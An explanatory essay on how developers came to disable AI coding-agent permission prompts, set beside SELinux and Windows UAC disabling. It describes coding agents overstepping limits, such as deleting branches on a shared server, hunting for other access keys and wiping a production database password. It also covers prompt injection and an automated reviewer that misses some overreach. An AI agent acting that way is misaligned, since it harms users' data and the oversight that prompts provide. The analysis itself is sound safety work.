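# How developer communities came to treat switching off AI agent safety controls as normal practice

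## Agent safety controls and how a norm forms around switching them off

AI coding agents are programs that use a large language model to edit files and run commands for a developer. Among the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. Because a command can destroy data or send it to a stranger, the agents' makers include safety controls. The most familiar is the permission prompt, which asks the user for approval before the agent acts. Many developers turn these prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them. Developers jokingly call this way of working YOLO mode, for "you only live once".

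The habit of switching off safety controls has precedents. System administrators disabled SELinux, a Linux component that limits what each program can access. Programmers wrote code that skipped TLS certificate checks, which confirm that a program has reached the right server. Windows users switched off User Account Control, the dialog that appears before a program gains administrator rights.

### From one command to a bypass flag

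Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, changes a few lines and proposes to run the project's tests with `npm test`. In Manual mode, it then stops and asks the user to decide. The example prompt in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place; and no.

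Answering "yes" to a permission prompt approves the command for one run, and the prompt returns the next time the agent tries to test its work. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow-rule in a settings file at the root of the project's repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. Permission to edit files, by contrast, expires when the session ends. A team can also put permission settings under version control so that every developer on the project gets the same rules.

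A more drastic option, which the permission prompt does not offer, is to quit and restart the agent with the bypass flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Nearly everything then runs without asking, though rules that forbid a command outright still apply, and Claude Code by default still asks before it deletes certain critical directories. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this setting for "isolated containers and VMs only", meaning walled-off environments that a developer can lose without serious harm. The setting is attractive because, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, nobody can start a large task and walk away with prompts on. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) thought that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

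### What the controls protect against

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four ways an agent can do harm. The simplest is an honest mistake, such as taking a shared database for a test copy. In overreach, the agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would have refused. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another hit a login error and began searching the machine for other access keys. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or program output that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

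A permission prompt can in principle catch any of these, because a person sees the command before it runs, but only if the person reads the command and can tell from it what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 80 of the reports to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

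The narrower an allow-rule is, the more it protects the user. With a rule for `npm test`, the agent must still ask before it deletes a branch or contacts an unknown server, so the user keeps some control. But the permitted command can itself be dangerous, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, and an agent with permission to edit files can change that script. A rule for all Python commands permits almost anything. Such "always allow" choices relieve fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says they "silently widen the trusted surface".

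Having users write permission rules in advance may not protect them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", and they approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

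A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, whatever the agent decides to do. It therefore limits the damage from mistakes, overreach and injected instructions, even if nobody recognises them. It doesn't protect what is inside it. The agent can still wreck its copy of the project, and an injected instruction can still make it send out a password if the sandbox holds the password and has an open network connection. Sandboxes also take upkeep, because each new tool needs configuring. Where a sandbox suits the work, it removes much of the need for permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's own figure of an 84% reduction.

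In automated review, a second AI model decides whether to allow an agent's action. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch mistakes and overreach, and added a separate scan for injected text. The reviewer still let through 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions.

The bypass flag turns off approval prompts but leaves any sandbox in place. A developer who uses it in a container with no network connection and no passwords has replaced the prompts with isolation. On a laptop that holds cloud credentials, the same flag leaves almost no protection. Someone who recommends the flag in a blog post or screenshot may not say which kind of machine they have in mind.

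### Habituation, social proof and two kinds of norm

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less by the end. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied. Something similar seems to happen with coding agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt, without notice, contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Boredom with a paid task could produce the same decline, and Anthropic published the figures to promote an alternative to prompts. But a third of the 107 practitioners who answered a question about this from Salerno and colleagues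 also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The bypass flag changes little for developers who already approve requests without reading them, except that they no longer have to click.

Unlike habituation, which can happen to a person working alone, a norm needs other people. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, and it influences behaviour because the common choice probably works. An injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of, and it influences behaviour through the prospect of praise or blame. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree.

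What people do can also differ from what they approve of, as the researchers showed in a hospital parking garage. They covered the floor with litter on some occasions and cleaned it on others, then watched what 139 visitors did with a handbill left on the windshield. In the littered garage 41% dropped it on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. When an assistant first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, drawing attention to the floor, the gap grew to 54% against 6%. Society disapproved of littering to the same degree throughout, but the evidence of what other people did varied. FORRT's *Social Norms* reports that a 2021 replication broadly supports the theory but found that even a single piece of litter can lead people to break the rule. The original theory predicted that one stray piece in a clean place would make them tidier.

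A warning can encourage a behavior by describing it as common. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) put marked pieces of petrified wood along paths in an Arizona national park and rotated the signs at the entrances. Visitors took 7.92% of the pieces when the sign stated that many before them had taken wood, and 1.67% when it carried a request not to take any. A security article that opens with how many developers run agents unprotected may similarly encourage readers to use the bypass flag.

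Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right or safe, and it affects security choices. *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that showed 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about security features. The most effective announcement gave the number of the user's friends who already had the features, and it led 37% more viewers to explore them. Social proof could also push people away from protection, although a test on Facebook cannot show how strong the effect is among programmers. Few people see how a stranger launches a coding agent, so developers have to infer what is normal from blog posts, talks, forum answers and shared settings files. People who work cautiously probably have less reason to post about it.

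The two norms can diverge within a single user of coding agents. In July 2025 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the software engineer Steve Yegge, who enjoyed giving agents ever more freedom. Yegge had let one into production systems, where it wiped a database password and locked the network. In the same passage, he called running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid" (Willison, 2025). A reader could conclude that respected engineers disable the checks, that nobody should, or both.

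In a study of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and the sample was not random, so the result does not show that knowledge makes developers careless. It does count against the idea that developers approve actions without close review only because they are unaware of the danger.

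### Two rival explanations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Earlier flights had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules but found people following NASA's procedures. Engineers made repairs, the shuttle kept returning safely, and the agency came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance.

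Vaughan's *System Effects* describes why the warnings were hard to read. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Others became routine, because damage was so frequent that it seemed to be how the machine worked. The belief that the fault posed no threat was "repeatedly reinforced by the safe return of each mission".

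With a coding agent, the sequence would start when a developer approves one action without reading it and nothing breaks. The developer would then add a broad allow-rule, use the bypass flag on a toy project, and eventually use it on a work laptop. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's concept to AI in this way, and Willison (2025), discussing Rehberger's essay that December, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a headline-grabbing loss. The parallel is limited because Vaughan's explanation also rests on schedule pressure and on a hierarchy in which each level of review relied on analysis from the level below. Freelance developers face schedule pressure but have no such hierarchy. A team that inherits a shared settings file fits the explanation better, since each newcomer may assume that somebody once checked the file.

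Uneventful sessions are some evidence that switching off safety controls is safe, but weaker evidence than they seem. If each session had a 1% chance of a serious accident, about 37% of developers would still have a clean record after 100 sessions (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and they could sincerely tell others that the practice is safe. Past sessions are an even poorer guide to the risk of prompt injection, because that risk depends on what attackers do next.

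Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who disregard security advice are often right to. Every user must spend effort on the advice every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise become victims. If following the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm takes up H hours of a victim's time, the advice is worthwhile only if it takes less than Δp × H hours a year to follow. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up 10 hours of each victim's time. Even advice that prevented every case would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley says experts miss this because they argue from the worst case, which in this example is 100 times the average harm, while users experience the average.

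The same comparison applies to permission prompts, here with invented numbers. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts each working day and spends 3 seconds on each. That takes 5 minutes a day, or 20 hours over a year of 240 working days. Careful reading lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 4%, and an accident takes 40 hours to repair. Reading the prompts therefore saves an expected 0.06 × 40, or 2.4 hours a year, so the developer does better without them. If the agent can reach a production database and an accident takes 1,000 hours to repair, the expected saving rises to 60 hours and the prompts are worth reading. The time spent and the time saved are equal when an accident takes about 333 hours to repair.

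Habituation reverses even the second result. Suppose the developer now clicks yes after one second, and that glance lowers the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point. The prompts then take 6.7 hours a year and save 5.

Herley wrote that most of the advice does some good. The argument also depends on how often harm occurs, and he complained that the security field seldom had the figures. It depends too on who bears the losses. Herley observed that banks absorbed most online fraud losses, which gave customers little reason to take precautions. When an agent leaks a customer database, much of the loss falls on the employer and the customers, so a developer who considers only their own time may reasonably switch off a control that is worth keeping once everyone's losses are counted.

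The two explanations disagree about whether the developer has misjudged the danger. In Vaughan's, the developer's sense of risk fades while the risk stays the same. In Herley's, the developer may judge the risk correctly but find that the control takes too much effort. If effort is the reason, a vendor should be able to win people back by making the control easier to use, but many who have stopped believing in the danger will leave even an easy control off. Both explanations could be true of the same developer at different times.

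Four questions help to tell these explanations apart, for SELinux, User Account Control and TLS checks as much as for coding agents. The first is why people switched the control off. Switching it off because it broke somebody's work suggests that the control's burden was the reason, while loosening it gradually after months without trouble suggests normalization. The second is how the advice to switch it off spread, and whether that advice included the vendor's conditions, such as "only in a container". The third is what the vendor changed: the wording of a warning, the number of prompts, the default, or the effort of switching the control off. The fourth is what happened after that change. This is usually the hardest to answer, because vendors rarely change one thing at a time and seldom publish how many people had the control switched off before.

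## SELinux: disabling it as the standard first step

Linux ordinarily lets the owner of a file decide who may read or change it. But owners make mistakes, and an attacker who takes over a program gains all the access of the account it runs under. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released as open source in December 2000, adds a second check that owners cannot waive. It labels every file and running program, and a central policy uses those labels to determine which programs may do what to which files. Security engineers call this mandatory access control. If an attacker takes over a web server, the policy can still keep the server out of users' home directories, even if the users have made their files readable to everyone.

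SELinux blocks whatever its policy does not allow, and the blocked program usually reports an ordinary failure. Unlike a coding agent, SELinux never prompts the user for permission.

### A wrong label and a misleading error

In *Chronicles of SELinux*, the Linux engineer Major Hayden (2015) works through a typical case. An administrator stores a website's pages in a new directory, `/web`, instead of `/var/www/html`, the default location on Red Hat's systems. Visitors get the error "403 Forbidden", and the web server's log attributes it to missing search permissions somewhere along the path. Neither message mentions SELinux. A directory listing shows nothing wrong, since anyone may enter the directory and read the file. The real cause appears only in the system journal, in a long line recording that a process labeled `httpd_t` tried to access a file labeled `default_t`. The policy does not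 let the web server read files with that label.

The proper fix takes two commands, which Electronic Design's *Don't Disable SELinux* (2017) gives for a directory named `/web`. The first, `semanage fcontext -a -t httpd_sys_content_t "/web(/.*)?"`, records that everything under `/web` is web content. The second, `restorecon -R -v /web`, applies the new label to the files. To use them, the administrator has to suspect SELinux and then find the right label among a great many. Running `setenforce 0` requires no such knowledge. It puts SELinux into permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them, and the page loads at once.

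`setenforce 0` appealed to people giving advice as well as to people in trouble. The right SELinux label differs from program to program, but the command to turn off enforcement is always the same, so somebody who knows nothing about the reader's machine can recommend it, and it will work whenever SELinux is the cause. The benefit is also easier to see than the loss of protection. Hayden's *Reprint: Stop Disabling SELinux!* describes frustrated administrators who check the firewall and file permissions, disable SELinux, see the application work and leave SELinux disabled. Hundreds of useful policies then do nothing because one of them caused a problem. The command is a reasonable brief test of whether SELinux is to blame, provided the administrator switches enforcement back on afterwards.

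A commenter on Robert Hashemian's blog complained in January 2013 that SELinux only ever got in the way and "hasn't once prevented an intrusion". An administrator can't easily know that, because a blocked attack may leave only a line in a log. *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris, 2008) cites several documented cases in which SELinux protected systems against real exploits. Still, the complaint fits Herley's explanation, the burden of the control, better than Vaughan's, because SELinux was getting in the way of the commenter's work.

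### How the advice travelled

By 2017 most recommendations on Stack Overflow and Reddit were to disable SELinux to get software running, according to William Wong, the editor who wrote the Electronic Design article. Wong, who admitted to having done it too, was giving an experienced reader's impression, not a count. In November 2013 a user of CentOS, a free version of Red Hat's commercial Linux, told a mailing list that the first result of a search for "disable selinux" was a set of instructions. The instructions were easy to find, though the user had searched for exactly that.

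Tutorials moved the step earlier. In Mark's *Install and Set Up Kubernetes on Linux*, "Disable Selinux" comes right after the reader names each machine, before anything has failed. A reader who follows such a guide never sees the denial that prompted the advice, so never learns whether the software would have worked with SELinux on.

Software vendors gave the same instruction with more authority. Cloudera's *Disabling SELinux*, part of the installation guide for its data-processing software CDH, says "You must disable SELinux on each host before you deploy CDH", although the steps beneath it select permissive mode. Cloudera later softened this in *Setting SELinux mode*, where permissive mode is for customers whose policies cause trouble during installation, and they can return to enforcement afterwards. But Cloudera's *SELinux*, for a newer product, again recommends disabling SELinux on every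 machine until the cluster is running. The tersest version, Cloudera's *Disable SELINUX*, consists of commands to paste. It gives no reason for them, no way to reverse them and no safer environment in which to run them, such as the containers that Anthropic names for its bypass flag. It then tells readers to check that the machine reports "Disabled", although the machine would report "Permissive" until the next restart.

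Other vendors took a similar approach to Cloudera's. Oracle's *Disabling SELinux* tells readers to edit the configuration file and restart. Chef, which makes tools for managing servers, requires permissive mode for its Chef 360 platform. IBM's *Setting up SELinux* (2016) offers a choice between disabling SELinux and setting up its permissions correctly, but gives commands only for disabling it or switching it to permissive mode.

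A vendor's instruction to disable SELinux works differently from a stranger's forum answer. A commenter on a CentOS blog post explained that it is hard to keep SELinux enforcing when a product needs vendor support and its first installation requirement is to disable SELinux. Social proof hardly matters here, because keeping SELinux on could mean losing the vendor's help.

The installation guide for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, shows how long a temporary workaround can last. Around December 2016, the guide told CentOS users to run `setenforce 0` because containers needed access to the host's files. It presented this as a temporary step: "You have to do this until kubelet can handle SELinux better." (The kubelet is the Kubernetes program that starts containers on each machine.) But the command's effect ended at the next restart, when SELinux could begin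 enforcing again and break the cluster. Georgiev, in *install-kubeadm*, fixed this by adding a line that makes permissive mode permanent. The edit was a sensible repair for anyone whose cluster had failed after a restart, but it also meant that enforcement would return only if somebody remembered to restore it.

Kubernetes' *Installing kubeadm* guide for version 1.36 still includes both commands, nearly ten years after the first version. It acknowledges that they effectively disable SELinux, repeats that the step is necessary until the kubelet improves, and lets readers skip it if they know how to configure SELinux themselves. Yet Kubernetes does work with SELinux enforcing, and its *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* (2026) advises people who run it that way to check their clusters before a coming change to how Kubernetes labels storage. Documentation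 for the same release therefore starts beginners with SELinux effectively disabled and experienced operators with it enforcing. Google Cloud's *Securing your containers using SELinux*, by contrast, explains how to switch enforcement on before installing Google's own Kubernetes product.

### The campaign against disabling

Hayden started the best-known protest, the website stopdisablingselinux.com. Its code repository dates from 31 May 2013, according to ecosyste.ms' *stopdisablingselinux.com*. Hayden's *Seriously, stop disabling SELinux* presents the site as a public service to "SELinux cowards everywhere". The link became a stock reply. In November 2013, when the CentOS user reported finding instructions at the top of a search, Gardner (2013) answered with only the site's address and a winking face.

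Lasyk, in *Stop disabling SELinux*, introduced a talk to security professionals in Krakow with the slogan "Every time you run setenforce 0, you make Dan Walsh weep." Walsh is the Red Hat engineer most closely associated with SELinux. His answer to when to run the command was "Theoretically never". Walsh (2013), in *echo 0> /selinux/enforce*, compared running it to the starship Enterprise lowering its shields.

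The CentOS project went further in July 2017 by refusing to spread advice to disable SELinux. Bowen (2017), in *No! Don't turn off SELinux!*, explained that before sharing articles about CentOS on social media, the project searched them for "SELinux AND disable" and rejected any that recommended disabling it. The post attributed the advice to supposed convenience or misinformation, and argued that SELinux was no longer as hard to use as it had been in 2010.

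Several of the 13 comments disputed that. One commenter described a fault caused by a file server's official package, which was simple to fix by relabelling but hard even for experienced users to diagnose. Another had spent hours on failures before tracing them to SELinux. Others blamed commercial vendors and open-source developers who never tested their programs with it. A few commenters took the project's side, including one who regularly used two diagnostic commands to get supposedly incompatible software working. The disagreement was largely about how much time SELinux takes. *SELinux & Return On Time Invested*, a reply to Hayden from an administrator who rarely opposes a security technology, bases its whole case on that time, arguing that SELinux solves few problems. Hayden later added a note to the original post conceding that many administrators found the benefit too small for the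 work, "which I totally understand".

The campaigners tried to create an injunctive norm by making the command embarrassing. Their message also publicised the opposite descriptive norm, because "stop disabling SELinux" implies that people generally disable it. Hayden wrote that most Linux users seemed to. The signs in the Arizona national park suggest that such a message can backfire. Whether this one did is unknown, because none of the campaigners published figures from before and after the campaign.

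### A smaller policy, switched on by default

The most important design change came years before the campaign. Fedora, the free Linux distribution in which Red Hat tries out new technology, first included SELinux in test releases of Fedora Core 2 in early 2004, with a strict policy that covered the whole system. By the third test release in April, the developers had turned SELinux off by default (Jones, 2004, *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*). Walsh (2004) recalled in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* that they had found hundreds of problems in the policy, and that SELinux clashed with systems that users had customised in unexpected ways.

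They responded with a targeted policy that confined nine background services exposed to attack, such as the web server and the name server, and left almost everything else to ordinary Linux permissions. If the web server still ran into trouble, an administrator could exempt it alone with a setting called a boolean and keep the other eight services confined. Fedora Core 3 shipped in November 2004 with this policy on by default. The developers gradually extended it to about 120 categories of confined program by early 2006, according to slides from the National Information Assurance Research Laboratory, and to several hundred applications by April 2008, according to Morris.

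Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported from conversations at Red Hat's office that a high percentage of Fedora developers had disabled SELinux during the second test release. Their machines would keep that setting through an upgrade, so they would not use the improved policy unless they re-enabled SELinux themselves, which Walters asked them to do.

No survey recorded how many systems had SELinux on before and after the switch to the targeted policy. The first figures come from Smolt, a program that sent details of Fedora machines to the project if their users agreed. It began collecting SELinux status with Fedora 8, three years after the switch. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux enabled on 46.7% of 347,347 machines, but Walsh (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, pointed out that Smolt counted every machine with no data as disabled. One reader had concluded from the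 website's figure that more people disliked SELinux than liked it. Morris (2008), in the same thread, obtained a figure of 94% for Fedora 8 alone.

Even the corrected figure has limits. Nemoy (2008), another participant in the discussion, estimated that Smolt covered only about a tenth of Fedora use. A year later, a developer asked whether machines reported during installation, before their owners had time to disable anything. Morris (2009), in *What I HATE about F11*, replied that they reported every month, and that the share with SELinux on jumped at each new release and then fell, though a significant majority kept it on. Morris also granted that users who declined to send reports might be more or less likely to disable SELinux. And because SELinux was on by default, a high figure doesn't show that people valued it, since many may never have noticed it.

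The Smolt data show how misleading experts' impressions can be. In July 2010 the Fedora developer Pádraig Brady wrote, "Nobody I know enables SELinux." Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, answered that 68.9% of reporting systems had SELinux enabled, and Gaudreault (2010), in the same thread, added that the status of another 18.7% was unknown. That leaves about 12% known to have it disabled. Brady may well have been right about friends and colleagues. Developers run unusual software and hit more denials than other users do, and they write many of the tutorials, so their habits can look universal.

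Fedora also made opting out less convenient. Leach (2008), in *Fedora 9 and Security*, complained that version 9 configured SELinux without letting users decline it, a choice version 8 had offered, and asked where it was written that Fedora must "force us to 'be good'". The published Smolt figures do not isolate the effect of that change.

### Permissive mode and tools that explain denials

Permissive mode was supposed to give administrators an alternative to disabling SELinux completely. Red Hat's *Disabling SELinux* "strongly recommends" it because a system with SELinux disabled creates files without labels. Anyone who wants enforcement back must first have the system relabel its files or risk a machine that won't start. In permissive mode, the system keeps labelling files and logs what SELinux would have blocked, so an administrator can fix those problems and return to enforcement. By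 2008, developers were also working on a version that applied to a single application.

Permissive mode, though, protects a system no more than disabling SELinux does. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* states that either one stops SELinux from protecting the system. Permissive mode helps only if administrators later switch to enforcing mode, and Kubernetes made it permanent. It is unclear how many others stayed in permissive mode, because Smolt counted both enforcing and permissive machines as "enabled". When a Fedora user asked Morris whether the 94% were enforcing, Morris answered no and hoped that Smolt was beginning to collect that information. The share of Fedora systems that SELinux was protecting in 2008 is therefore unknown.

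Some tools addressed the misleading error directly. Fedora Core 6, released in October 2006, introduced setroubleshoot, which alerts the user when SELinux blocks something, tries to identify the cause and often suggests a command to fix it. Another tool, audit2why, identifies the rule behind a denial. In a 2008 conference talk covered by Edge (2008) in *OLS*, Morris described the improvement as replacing a black box with a "transparent box", but warned that users might follow the suggested fixes blindly. The danger is clear with audit2allow, which converts logged denials into rules that permit the same actions. An administrator who accepts its output without reading it may give a program far more access than it needs, much as a broad allow-rule does for a coding agent.

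Morris reported that, judging by community feedback, setroubleshoot had made SELinux much easier to live with. There are no figures on whether it led more people to keep SELinux on. It may have had the opposite effect on Brady, who in 2010 gave "hundreds of errors in the applet thingy" as the reason for always disabling SELinux after a short test. The applet was probably setroubleshoot's alert window. Gaudreault, who had reported no more than 30 denials in almost a year, suspected a labelling fault on Brady's machine. When labels are wrong throughout a system, setroubleshoot produces so many alerts that its clear explanations, useful for an occasional denial, become tiresome.

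### Enforcement without a switch on Android

Google did not give Android users this choice. Android 4.3, released in 2013, ran SELinux in permissive mode. Version 4.4 enforced it for a few critical system processes, and version 5.0, released in 2014, enforced it throughout. The settings menu has no switch for it, and Google's compatibility rules require manufacturers to ship devices in enforcing mode. To turn it off, an owner has to gain administrator access to the phone or install a modified system. No figure comparable to Smolt's exists for Android, and one would be weak evidence of users' preferences because most of them have no practical way to opt out.

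Google had an advantage over Fedora because Google and the phone manufacturers decide where system files go and which system services run, and can test the policy against them before a phone goes on sale. A server administrator may put web pages in `/web`, or install a database whose maker never tested it with SELinux. The strict policy of 2004 failed because of this kind of variety.

### Removing one way to disable SELinux

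Fedora and the Linux kernel eventually removed one way of disabling SELinux, although not the one in the tutorials. Early in startup, before loading a policy, the system could tell the kernel to disable SELinux until the next restart. To allow this, the kernel had to keep its security hooks, the pointers it uses to call SELinux's checks, in writable memory. An attacker able to write to that memory might turn off the checks. Fedora's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020) proposed removing the feature so that the kernel could make the hooks read-only after startup, and Fedora 34 removed it.

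The kernel developers removed SELinux's runtime disable feature gradually. According to Corbet (2023) in *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, they deprecated it in 2020, later added a five-second startup delay for systems that used it, raised the delay to 15 seconds, and removed the feature in version 6.4. Only one person reported a problem during that time. It affected a test machine, and the documented replacement solved it.

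The removal caused little trouble partly because other ways to disable SELinux remained. Anyone can still do so by adding `selinux=0` to the kernel's startup options. The old line `SELINUX=disabled` in the configuration file still stops the system from loading a policy, so SELinux blocks nothing. The change did not affect `setenforce 0`. That single complaint shows that few people depended on the old mechanism, but there is no count of how many systems ran without SELinux before or after the change.

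## Windows User Account Control: prompts people learned to dismiss

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in January 2007, asked the user for permission, much as a coding agent does, whereas SELinux blocked programs without asking. Microsoft collected usage data from volunteers' computers and published some of it, so there is better evidence of how people responded to UAC than to SELinux.

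### One person with two sets of rights

Windows had long separated administrators, who can change the whole system, from standard users, who can't, but more than 90% of Windows users ran as administrators, according to Johansson in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*. Standard accounts were frustrating to use. On Windows XP, for example, a traveller with one could not change the time zone. But running as an administrator gave any malicious program the user ran full control of the computer.

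Vista let people remain administrators while taking administrator rights away from most of their programs. Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, explained the design in *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on the company's blog about building Windows 7. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two security tokens, which record what a program may do. One has a standard user's rights, and the other has full administrator rights. The web browser and word processor run with the first token. If a program needs the second, perhaps to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows asks for approval on a protected screen that other programs cannot imitate. An administrator clicks once to agree, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's password.

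Approving a User Account Control prompt gives administrator rights to the program, not just to a single action. An approved installer can do anything an administrator can, so the user is deciding whether to trust whoever made it.

### Annoying users to reach developers

CRN's *Microsoft Exec* quotes David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had helped develop UAC, as telling the RSA security conference in April 2008, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious." Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and other companies to stop writing programs that needed administrator rights. Cross said it took "a heavy hammer" to change the habits of a whole industry.

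Because nearly all customers were administrators, developers could make a program depend on administrator rights without noticing. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a magazine article from July 2009, describes many of these dependencies as unintentional. Before Vista, such a program worked well for most customers. Under Vista it triggered a prompt, perhaps every time it started. The developer could often remove the prompt by changing the program, for example by saving its settings in the user's folder instead of a system folder, but the customer could only put up with it, complain, buy something else or turn UAC off.

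Fathi's figures suggest that the pressure worked. In the first months after Vista's release, 775,312 different programs and tasks produced prompts. By August 2008 the number was 168,149, a fall of 78%. Over the same period, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. (A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours.)

Nobody compared Vista with a version that lacked UAC, and Fathi acknowledged another cause for the decline in prompts. People install a lot of software on a new computer and less as it ages, so prompts would have become rarer even if no developer had changed anything. The list of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts is stronger evidence. Parts of Windows itself took 17 places on the original list and 29 after Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update, although that update had removed some of Windows' own prompts. Other companies' programs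 therefore dropped from 33 places to 21. Fixes by the makers of popular programs would produce this drop, but fewer new installations could also have pushed some installers off the list.

Microsoft was also slow to fix its own software. Windows itself caused about 40% of all UAC prompts, and outside developers could do nothing about those. People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often got two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

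Makers of server software responded differently to SELinux, and several told customers to disable it. One likely reason is that a UAC prompt interrupted the customer and named the program, whereas an SELinux denial looked like an ordinary fault. Another is that a consumer software company had little hope of talking millions of home users through a security setting, so changing the program was easier.

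The pressure depended on people leaving UAC on, because those who turned it off no longer saw the prompts and had no reason to complain about them. Each annoyed user helped slightly to make software safer for everyone else, including people who never read a prompt. Herley's comparison of effort with avoided harm leaves out this kind of benefit, and a developer considering only their own interests would have had no reason to count it when deciding whether to keep UAC on.

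### How many people turned it off

UAC was a popular joke by 2008, and Apple made a television commercial mocking it, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). After Cross's remark, HotHardware's *Microsoft* observed that many people had responded to UAC by searching Google for "how to disable UAC". A systems engineer told CRN that UAC had improved security, and that "advanced users know how to get around" the annoyances. On the Techgage forum, the post *UAC in Windows 7 Should be Slightly Less Annoying* welcomed Microsoft's plans for the next version but predicted that UAC would still be "the very first thing I disable." The writer added "Call me a rebel", evidently aware that Microsoft disapproved and pleased to defy it.

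The editor of *Maximum PC* claimed in the magazine's March 2008 issue that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) responded to this claim with data from 9 million sessions between October and December 2007, excluding computers on Microsoft's network and test versions of Vista. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

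That is far from "most users turn it off", even allowing for faults in the data. Cross later described the 88% as a share of all Vista users, but the published figure counts sessions, so someone who logs on five times a day counts more than someone who logs on once. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative, as with Fedora's Smolt figures. The rise from 84% does not necessarily mean that anyone turned UAC back on. Vista's first buyers probably included more enthusiasts, and later buyers may have left the setting alone.

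UAC was on by default, and Fathi admitted that the switch was hard to find, which must explain much of the 88%. As with SELinux on Fedora, the figure is weak evidence of whether people valued the control. Like the Fedora developer who knew nobody using SELinux, *Maximum PC*'s editor may have generalised from a small circle of experienced users. Readers who believed the magazine would have thought that turning UAC off was normal, although it was on in about seven sessions in eight.

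The complaints Fathi published were about the burden of the prompts. One user disliked being "continuously asked" to confirm instructions they had just given. Another found the constant requests annoying but liked that children had to ask for a password. None of the quoted users described losing their fear of malware after months without trouble, which is what normalization would look like. But Microsoft had asked for feedback on a product, so it was more likely to hear about annoyance.

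### Approving without reading

Users could leave UAC on without paying attention to its prompts. According to Fathi, home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1. Fathi was concerned that they were answering out of habit, and added that many would call this "entirely predictable". Critics on Slashdot's *Microsoft Designed UAC to Annoy Users* had already complained that Microsoft was training people to ignore warnings.

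A high approval rate, however, is weak evidence of carelessness. Most prompts appear because the user has just started an installer or opened a system setting, and approving those is correct, so a careful person might approve 95% of prompts. Fathi reports stronger evidence from a Microsoft laboratory study, in which only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC prompt and some did not remember seeing one at all.

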